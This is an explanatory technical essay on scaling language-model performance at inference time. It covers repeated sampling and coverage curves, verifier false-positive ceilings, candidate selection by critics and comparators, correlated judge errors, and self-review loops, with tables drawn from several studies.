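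On each of two imaginary benchmarks, a single run solves 25% of the problems on average. In the first, the chance p that one run solves a given problem is 0.25 for every problem. In the second, p varies between problems and follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1.5.

| Runs | Unsolved, all p = 0.25 | Unsolved, p spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 11.2% |
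| 1,000 | practically 0% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 1.1% |

On the second benchmark, α is 0.5, so cutting the unsolved share to a tenth of its current value takes 100 times as many runs. If α were 0.25, it would take 10,000 times as many.

Distributions other than the Beta can also produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any density that behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b, and that, under mild conditions, no other density does. If p is always above some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially.

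The coverage curve keeps climbing slowly over four orders of magnitude in the number of runs because the benchmark's problems vary in difficulty for that model. The model does not improve from one run to the next, so run 10,000 on a given problem is exactly as likely to succeed as run 1.

It also means you can forecast the curve without drawing all the runs. Their method fits a distribution of p to a modest number of runs per problem and calculates the curve from that distribution. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, this cut the relative error by about a factor of ten compared with fitting a line to the coverage curve. The forecast is harder when no run has solved some of the problems. After 100 failures, a problem with p = 0.001 looks the same as one with p = 0, so the method has to estimate these small values from the rest of the distribution. If p is actually 0 for some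 of these problems, the forecast will be too optimistic.

### Whether a rare success is a capability

The dispute about reinforcement learning depends partly on whether a rare success counts as a capability, because Yue and colleagues base their case on coverage at large k. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program marks each of the model's answers right or wrong and training makes the answers marked right more likely. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model started behind its trained version but was about 9 points ahead by 128 runs. Other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base model and still lost the lead as the number of runs grew. Coverage at 256 runs fell as training went on.

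They think the training makes the model more likely to use some lines of reasoning it already had, and less likely to use others that would have solved different problems. As further evidence, they report that the base models were already likely to write the kind of reasoning the trained models produced. Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one, did extend coverage beyond the base model's.

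One objection to measuring coverage at large k is that it rewards guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Beyond Pass@k*, using probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values in the test set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage within 2^13 (8,192) runs. But 100 random guesses from those 30 values would have a 97% chance of including the right one, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model can work out a probability.

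They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its runs, and show how the usual measure relates to it. Writing G(τ) for Cover@τ,

coverage at k runs = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) G(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

This is a weighted average of G over all thresholds. With k = 1, every threshold counts equally, which gives single-run accuracy. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. With k = 128, about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2.3%, so the score depends almost entirely on what the model does less than once in forty runs.

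Requiring a little reliability changed the ranking. On a harder set of probability problems, the model without reinforcement learning again had clearly the highest coverage at large k, but its score dropped sharply when a problem had to be solved in 2.5% of runs. On five kinds of problem that differed from the training examples, it solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its runs and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. The best reinforcement-trained version solved 33.6% and 23.3% at those thresholds.

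Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem. On school mathematics problems, nearly all the rare successes they read contained valid reasoning. They also looked at the seven problems from the 2024 AIME competition that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of runs. One solution skipped too many steps to judge, but the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the other six problems. The reinforcement-trained model did so for four out of six. Base models also overtook reinforcement-trained ones on programming tasks, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

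Brown and colleagues did a similar check, reading 105 chains of reasoning that led the smaller Llama to an answer marked correct on GSM8K. Over 90% were valid. On the hardest problems, 11 of 15 were valid, and three of the other four came from one problem whose official answer is wrong. The smaller model sometimes gave that wrong answer, so coverage counted the problem as solved. The larger model never gave it in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only GSM8K problem it was scored as failing.

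The hand checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but six competition problems is a very small sample, and the models checked were fairly capable. I expect guesses to make up a good part of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, because a model that small can hardly complete a mathematical argument and many MATH answers are short.

Which measure suits a pipeline depends on whether anything in it can recognise a rare success. If the pipeline has a proof checker, its score is coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at whatever k the compute budget allows. Without such a check, a measure that requires a minimum success rate on each problem describes the model better.

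### Agents that search for information

The results on reinforcement learning came from models that answer without outside help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with an agent that can search a small collection of documents. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is coverage over k runs with at most T rounds of searching in each. T matters because some questions need searches in sequence. For example, an agent has to look up a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. Rerunning an agent that gets only one search won't help unless the model already knows the director's name.

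Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitation of expert examples. They then gave each version 64 runs per problem, with up to five rounds. The test set had 100 problems of each kind.

| Problems solved at least once | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
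| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the sequential questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five problems that the original model did not, and failed one that the original solved. Its lead also grew with the number of runs, whereas in the earlier work the base models caught up with the trained ones. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do.

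The evidence for that is thin. On mathematics, which the training didn't include, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so a few problems seem to switch by luck. Six sequential questions also switched, five in one direction and one in the other. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine sequential questions that the model trained by imitation missed, and the reverse happened only once.

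The study defines an expansion as a problem that the original model can't solve in any number of runs, but 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 5%. Its analysis of the mechanism also found that training shifted weight among strategies the original model already used, mostly improving how the agent put the retrieved facts together, so the original model probably had some small chance of solving the new problems. Training extended coverage at 64 runs, which may be all that matters to someone paying for the runs, but this doesn't show that any problem went from impossible to possible. The study also covers just one fairly small model.

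### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Open problems that require formal proofs avoid two of these difficulties. A model can't guess its way to a valid Lean proof, and it can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, in which a model has to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them in August 2026 as the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open.

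Every model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. An attempt was more than a single answer, because the agent could write programs, consult an offline library of papers and keep revising its proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Two older OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

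Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and variations in the set-up. Over all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

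Erdős's Problem 1, from 1931, is probably his oldest open problem. The problem is to determine how large the numbers in a set must get if no two of its subsets have the same sum. GPT-6 Astra found that they can be smaller than Erdős conjectured.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom report that 56 of the other problems had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, with no successes. GPT-6 Astra solved three problems at least half the time and succeeded in 2 of 178 attempts on the rest. Those three were therefore fairly easy for it, and two more were within reach of a small number of attempts. For most of the others, the chance of success per attempt is either very low or zero, and two to five attempts are too few to tell which.

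All the attempts together took over $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solved problems. Even this slightly overstates the gain from the extra attempts. In the benchmark run, the software charged GPT-6 Astra at an older model's lower prices, so failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. That run also solved Problem 1, but the solution didn't count because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Because budgets and set-ups varied, these figures don't give a proper coverage curve, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic test of how the number of solutions grows with the number of attempts and the budget per attempt.

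OpenAI's own figures look far lower. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra*, the company said the tokens behind ten solutions to open problems cost about $2,000. That figure covers only the successes. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems and failed, though without spending much on each. Epoch's costs include the failures and the work of formalising a proof, which can be enormous. For one earlier result by an OpenAI model, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

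At the start of the year, reports of AI successes were already leaving out the failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, of which only one to two percent had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was similar, at 3%, but on problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The list combines results from different solvers and budgets, so it doesn't measure any one model's coverage. But GPT-6 Astra hadn't solved 12 of the 17 in Epoch's tests, and at least five of those 12 must be among the 56 problems on which it had failed repeatedly. Those failures came from a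 handful of attempts by one model in one set-up, and the problems were solved within about two months.

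## Recognising the right answer

A pipeline has to return one answer, so coverage only helps if something picks a right candidate from the pool. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

chance of success = chance that the pool contains a right answer × chance that the selector then picks one

The second factor can be small. Brown and colleagues' selectors, for example, gained almost nothing from thousands of extra runs on MATH. A selector does better when judging an answer is easier than producing one.

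### Why judging can be easier than producing

Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes a long search, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A language model that reviews a finished answer can have a similar advantage. It needs to find only one faulty step to reject the answer, whereas writing a correct answer requires getting every step right. When it compares two answers, it can focus on where they differ.

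The software-repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues shows that a model can have this advantage when it judges its own work. GPT-5.4 nano wrote the eight patches for each task and judged them without help from a stronger model. The selector therefore had no information the model lacked, as the third premise of the argument for a ceiling states, but selection still raised the score from 67.0% to 76.4%.

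The size of the advantage depends on the task. Sunkaraneni's group also applied critics and comparisons to five answers per problem from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, success rose from 59.5% to 99.0%. On AlphaNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a set of observations, it rose by 0.1 points. This is probably because a reader can check a plan for moving blocks one move at a time, but can check a choice between two hypotheses only by answering the question again.

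Judging a partial solution can be as hard as solving the whole problem. Suppose the task is to find inputs that make a logic circuit output "true". Anyone can check a complete set of inputs by running the circuit. But if a pipeline chooses one input at a time, checking its first choice means determining whether any setting of the other inputs would still make the output "true". Sunkaraneni's group proves that this question is NP-complete, so there is no known fast method for answering it. A good check on final answers therefore doesn't automatically give a pipeline a good check on each step.

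### The ceiling set by a fallible check

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that there is a limit to how much resampling can help. They consider a pipeline that samples answers until one passes a check, such as a test suite, and returns that one.

Suppose a run is right with probability p, and the check accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. One run then produces a right, accepted answer with probability p and a wrong, accepted answer with probability (1 − p)f. So an accepted answer is right with probability

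p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of runs doesn't appear in this formula. If p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or 83%, whether the pipeline found it on the first attempt or the thousandth.

More attempts only make it less likely that nothing passes. Iyengar gives the exact chance of returning a right answer within N attempts. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the check accepts a run, it is

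[p / s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The table applies this to the same check, with f = 0.05, on two problems.

| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Right answer returned, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Right answer returned, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 83% | 63% | 17% |
| In the limit | 100% | 83% | 100% | 17% |

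For the first few attempts, the check is nearly as good as a perfect one. The gap between the two columns then grows, especially on the harder problem, where wrong answers that pass outnumber right ones by about five to one. For even half of the accepted answers to that problem to be right, f would have to be about 1%. A check can therefore work well on ordinary problems but be nearly useless for recognising the rare right answers that wide sampling finds.

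Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no number of attempts will let a weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model's accuracy in a single run is higher than the accuracy of the weak model's answers that pass the check.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose original tests miss many bugs. Other researchers had extended both sets with much more thorough tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the pipeline's check and the extended ones to determine whether a program was actually correct. For each model, all from 2024 or earlier, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

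Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the extended tests more often. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families, and some models were too weak to match one run of GPT-4o with any amount of resampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

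For example, a program written by the model CodeGen-6B was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded each one down to a whole number. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less deeply and therefore write more fragile code. The formula offers a simpler explanation. With f fixed at 0.05, 17% of accepted answers are wrong for a model with p = 0.2, but only about 1% for a model with p = 0.8, because the second model makes fewer mistakes. Iyengar finds that f itself is higher for stronger models, on these two benchmarks and on CodeContests, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler and more likely to pass the tests. A stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable, since it makes so few mistakes.

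Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They gave a right program a value of 1, a wrong one a penalty of up to 8, and no program a value of 0, and they treated computation as free. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and when the penalty was high enough, it was zero. For the Code Llama and Command models, the best number was much higher when the penalty was small, and the researchers couldn't explain why these models differed.

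Even when each attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the last, the number of useful attempts is limited, because repeated failure is evidence that the task is hard. In the paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with an average success rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a rate of 0.13. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. After one rejected attempt, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and after two it drops to 3%. An accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. So if accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average.

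### Where the limit applies

Stroebl and colleagues describe their theoretical result as domain-independent. The algebra holds in any domain, but the result covers only a particular kind of check.

The ceiling exists only if the check's false-positive rate, f, is above zero, so a proof checker doesn't impose one. The ceiling is also fixed only while the check stays the same. If a second check has the same false-positive rate of 0.05 and its errors are independent of the first one's, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both. The ceiling then rises from 83% to 99% on the problem with p = 0.2, and from 17% to 80% on the one with p = 0.01.

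The formula applies only if the pipeline also treats all accepted answers alike. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish this kind of verification, which accepts or rejects each answer separately, from ranking, which compares candidates. If three programs pass the tests and only one handles an empty list, comparing them might identify it. The formula doesn't bound what a selector can achieve by examining the accepted answers further.

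### Amplifying a slight preference

Sunkaraneni and colleagues study selectors that do compare candidates, and their theory is much more optimistic. They separate coverage from what they call identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes a right candidate from a wrong one. Their example of a task with one unmarked wrong answer shows that sampling alone can't provide that evidence. But repetition can strengthen even weak evidence if some already exists.

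Their pipeline draws k candidates. It sends each to a critic m times and removes any candidate that a critic rejects. It then compares every pair of survivors r times, and a majority decides each pair. The candidate that wins the most pairs is the answer. The chance of failure satisfies

failure ≤ chance that no candidate is right + k² × (1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²)

Here β is the lowest chance that one critic call rejects a wrong candidate. The comparator has an edge of σ, so it picks the right candidate from any right–wrong pair with probability at least 1/2 + σ.

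The second term bounds the probability that some wrong candidate survives the critics and beats a right one. A wrong candidate survives m independent critics with probability at most (1 − β)^m. If it survives, it wins the majority against a given right candidate with probability at most e^(−2rσ²), by Hoeffding's inequality, which also bounds the error of a vote. The risk from one pair is therefore at most the product of these two bounds, and the total risk is at most k² times that product, because there are at most k² pairs. If none of these errors occurs, every right survivor beats every wrong one. With U wrong survivors, each right survivor then has at least U wins and each wrong one has at most U − 1, so the winner is right.

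The edge can therefore be slight. If the comparator picks the right candidate 60% of the time, the edge is 0.1, and without critics it takes 231 votes to push the bound for one pair below 1%. The bound is cautious, since by Condorcet's formula a majority of 101 votes at 60% is already right 97.9% of the time. As the edge shrinks, the number of votes needed grows with 1/σ². For eight candidates, pushing the whole second term below 1% takes 439 votes on each of 28 pairs, or over 12,000 calls. With an edge of 0.4, it takes 29 votes per pair.

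The theorem also assumes that critics never reject a right candidate. If they sometimes do, each added critic removes more wrong candidates but also risks removing a right one. In the software-repair experiment, with five critics per patch, the success rate was 75.8% without the critics, 76.4% when only patches that no critic approved were removed, and 76.0% when all five had to approve. The largest of these differences is three tasks out of 500.

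Judging cannot reduce the first term, and more candidates can reduce it only to the share of blind spots. In the same experiment, 89% of the tasks that the pipeline failed had no correct patch among the eight candidates, and doubling the pool to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. One of the researchers, Galanti (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting*, calls the remaining 21% the blind-spot region. The paper is rightly more careful, because a model that fails a task eight or sixteen times may still solve it once in a thousand attempts, so the true share of blind spots could be well below 21%.

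### How much the selector recovered

The group tested several models and kinds of task. In the table, "one run" is the average success rate of the candidates in the pool. For software repair, the simple rule is to pick the patch most similar to the others. For mathematics it is to take a majority vote, and for competitive programming it is to run the published example tests. The software-repair rows use comparisons without critics.

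| Task and model | One run | Simple rule | Selector | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Software repair, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| Harder MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% |
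| Formal proofs, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5% | none | 25.0% | 32.3% |

For GPT-5.4 nano, the group reports that the full selector, with critics, recovered 78.3% of the gain a perfect selector would have made. That calculation uses a separate run that scored 67.0% as the baseline. With the pool's own average of 68.4% as the baseline, the figure is about 75%.

The mathematics results look the strongest, beating majority voting by a wide margin. But the judge was another model, Qwen3-1.7B, which may be better at mathematics than the older models whose answers it compared. A judge that solved each problem itself and picked the matching answer would produce the same figures. Judging also took 98% of the tokens. On the MATH problems, the judge wrote about 34 times as many tokens as the model that produced the solutions, so a majority vote using the same number of tokens could have included around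 280 runs instead of eight. The comparison shows that good selection is possible on these problems, but not that it is the best use of computation.

Comparing candidates worked better than scoring them one at a time. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems, critics alone reached 62.8% with eight candidates, below the majority vote. As the pool grew from two candidates to eight, the share of problems on which the critics gave several candidates the same top score rose from 56% to 93%.

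The clearest evidence that a selector benefits from more information comes from an experiment that varied only that information. The group took a fixed pool of patches by Qwen3.6-27B, with coverage of 79.2%, and had the same model compare them, first seeing only the patches and then with access to the surrounding code. Access to the code raised the comparator's edge from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, though the selector still missed most of the available gain.

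Selection can also do harm. On CommonGen, where a model writes a sentence containing a given set of concepts, comparisons lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0% because the comparator's preferences didn't match the requirement to include every concept. On Gemma's patches, the selector scored below both the similarity rule and a rule that took the shortest patch. On Blocksworld, a simple program that checks plans did exactly as well as the critics and comparisons, using less than a sixth of the tokens.

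### When votes repeat the same mistake

The theorem needs independent votes and an edge on every right–wrong pair. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured edges averaged over many pairs, and a positive average is a much weaker condition. An average edge of 0.1 could come from a comparator that is right 60% of the time on every pair, or from one that is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. A second vote would not help the latter, because it would always match the first.

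The paper's figures suggest that real judges are closer to the second case. The pipeline solved 75.48% of the software tasks with one vote per pair, 76.16% with three, and 75.89% with fifteen. The paper doesn't explain the early plateau, but we would expect one if the comparator repeats most of its remaining mistakes on every vote.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed. It gave the successful attempt the higher score in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.4% with sixteen. If each evaluation had been independently right 74.7% of the time, a majority vote of fifteen would have been right about 98% of the time. Asking three different questions about each attempt raised accuracy to 78.3%, slightly more than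 sixteen repetitions did.

Asking a judge about the same candidate repeatedly and taking the majority verdict can even make selection worse. Iyengar assigns each candidate its own probability of being accepted in a single call, and points out that the majority of many calls accepts every candidate whose probability is above one half. Suppose half of all candidates are right and the judge always accepts those. It accepts 30% of the wrong candidates with probability 0.7 each, and never accepts the rest. With one call per candidate, the judge accepts 21% of wrong candidates (f = 0.21), and 83% of accepted answers are right. With very many calls, the majority accepts the full 30% (f = 0.30), and only 77% of accepted answers are right.

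In general, repetition makes accepted answers less reliable when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found that real language-model judges meet this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA's science questions. On MATH-500, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

### Panels of judges and trained scorers

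Using several different judges should make repeated mistakes less common, but how much less is in dispute. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

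effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but they would have been right practically 100% of the time if their errors were independent. On three sets of questions, the best single judge scored about the same as the panel or clearly better, though it's only possible to tell which judge is best after seeing the answers. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Mistakes in checking a proof or a program could be less correlated.

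Other evidence is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten unanimous judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and finds that shared errors persist across model families and prompt styles. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated the most confident mistakes of a cheaper kind of judge in 96% of verdicts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. That sample was deliberately extreme, since confident mistakes tend to occur on misleading items.

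By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming. Errors can overlap this little without being independent. For example, two independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would share only 11% of the errors that either makes. Still, most of the mistakes in the study were not shared, so a second model could catch some of them.

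Developers can return the candidate that a reward model scores highest instead of asking a general model for a verdict. This ranks the answers rather than treating all accepted ones alike, but it also has a ceiling. As the pool grows, the selected answer's score moves closer to the top of the scale, and Iyengar proves that the success rate on a problem approaches the share of right answers among those top scores. If some flawed answers get the highest scores, more sampling makes the reward model more likely to select one. This would explain why Brown and colleagues gained so little from their reward model at 10,000 runs.

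A scorer's reported accuracy can also overstate how well it picks the right answer. For one set of scores on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a right attempt outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when both came from the same task. Attempts at easy tasks got higher scores overall, which raises the first figure but doesn't help a pipeline choose between attempts at the same task. Kwok and colleagues add that reward models often fail outside the domain of their training data, so they prefer a general model with a prompt.

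The best-equipped selectors have both a stronger judge and knowledge of the particular problem. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each code repository and wrote a checklist for a good fix. GPT-5 then used the checklist to score 16 patches by the smaller model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

| Way of choosing among 16 patches | Tasks solved |
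|---|---|
| Random pick | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 judging each patch directly | 50.2% |
| Checklist from the repository | 54.2% |
| Coverage | 65.6% |

The checklist recovered 56% of the possible gain. Two stronger models supplied the judgement, and either might have solved many of the tasks directly, so this result doesn't show what Qwen3-Coder could do alone. Tests written by a model did worse than direct judgement, even though running code seems more objective. The tests may fail to run, or may not separate good patches from bad ones.

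The benchmark's own tests may also accept incorrect patches. In a sample of patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the checklist, GPT-5 rated 54% of the checklist's objections as substantive, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. If those ratings are right, all these experiments count some incorrect patches as solved.

Iyengar proposes measuring whether additional money should go to more candidates or better judging, since the answer depends on the model, the task and the judge. A developer collects a small set of problems with known answers, estimates how often the model is right and how the judge errs, and calculates the best split of the budget. On stored results from seven benchmarks, this method came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model or always adding judges, lost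 at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

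## When a model reviews its own work

When every answer in the pool is wrong, selection can't help, but a review loop might, because the model criticises a draft and then writes a new version.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced the best-known review loop in *Self-Refine* (2023). It uses one model and three prompts:

1. The model writes a first draft.
2. A second prompt shows the model the task and the draft, and asks for feedback. It includes examples of good feedback, which point to a particular passage and propose a particular change.
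3. A third prompt contains the task, every draft so far and the feedback on each, and asks for a better draft.

The second and third steps repeat until the feedback contains no more suggested changes or the loop reaches its limit (four rounds in the experiments). In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the next draft uses.

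In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model starts each attempt afresh instead of editing the last one. An evaluator scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, the model uses it and its score to write a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The prompt for the next attempt includes the most recent notes, up to three. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt. The evaluator can be the model itself, a simple rule, a set of tests or a comparison with the answer key, and much of the later dispute is about which of these an experiment used.

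The second premise of the argument for a ceiling doesn't hold for either loop, because a model that sees a draft or notes no longer samples from its original distribution. But if the model writes the critique without help, the third premise still holds, because the loop adds computation but no new information about the problem. The loop then helps only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

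### Repairing and spoiling

Suppose each round repairs a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d. If a share a of the answers is right before a round, then

share right after the round = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Each round multiplies the difference between the accuracy and c/(c + d) by 1 − c − d. If c and d are both between 0 and 1, the accuracy therefore approaches c/(c + d), whatever its starting value.

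The table shows an illustration with made-up rates, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1.

| Rounds of review | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 55% | 76% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| In the limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The same reviewer raises accuracy from the weaker starting point and lowers it from the stronger one. A round of review raises accuracy only if c/d, the ratio of the repair rate to the spoil rate, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before the round. At 50% accuracy, the repair rate only has to exceed the spoil rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate, because there are 19 right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair.

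A large vote settles on one answer, but a review loop keeps changing answers even after its accuracy levels off. In the illustration, each further round corrects 6.7% of all the answers and changes another 6.7% from right to wrong.

Suppose the model ignores the draft and solves the problem again, with success rate p. The review then corrects a wrong answer with probability c = p and spoils a right one with probability d = 1 − p, so the limit is p, the accuracy of a single run. To do better, the model has to use the draft, either by keeping right answers more often than it would have written them or by learning something from the wrong ones.

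The main assumption is that c and d are constant. But a loop probably repairs the easy problems first, so c should fall as the remaining wrong answers get harder. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same model and tests this assumption. For Llama 3 8B, both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds. Predictions of accuracy over five rounds, based on the rates measured in one, closely matched the results for the models and benchmarks tested. Accuracy also converged to the same level when the share of right first answers was fixed at different values from 0% to 100%.

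Their loop showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again. Self-Refine keeps the whole history in the prompt, so its rates could change more from round to round. The models were also fairly old, and the strongest was GPT-4 Turbo.

The limit depends on c and d, which depend on the prompt and the model, so a better reviewer has a higher limit. Yang's group found that a bad prompt lowers it. When the group asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" about school word problems, the model's accuracy fell round by round. The group therefore goes too far in writing that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning review without outside feedback.

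### Experiments that used the answer key

Some early successes of review loops came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point this out about two influential methods, one of them Reflexion, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. With this stopping rule, the model revised only its wrong answers. In the notation above, this sets d to zero, so accuracy cannot fall.

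Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with the answer key and without it.

| Model and benchmark | One run | Key decides when to stop | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
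| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rises, but only with the answer key. When d is zero, the share of problems still unsolved after t rounds is (1 − a)(1 − c)^t, which has the same form as the coverage formula. These experiments therefore measured how often at least one attempt was right, not whether the model could recognize a right answer.

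GPT-3.5 could have made its gain on CommonSenseQA with hardly any reasoning. Each question has five options. If the model had tried two of the other four at random whenever its first choice was wrong, it would have found the right one half the time and raised its score from 75.8% to about 88%.

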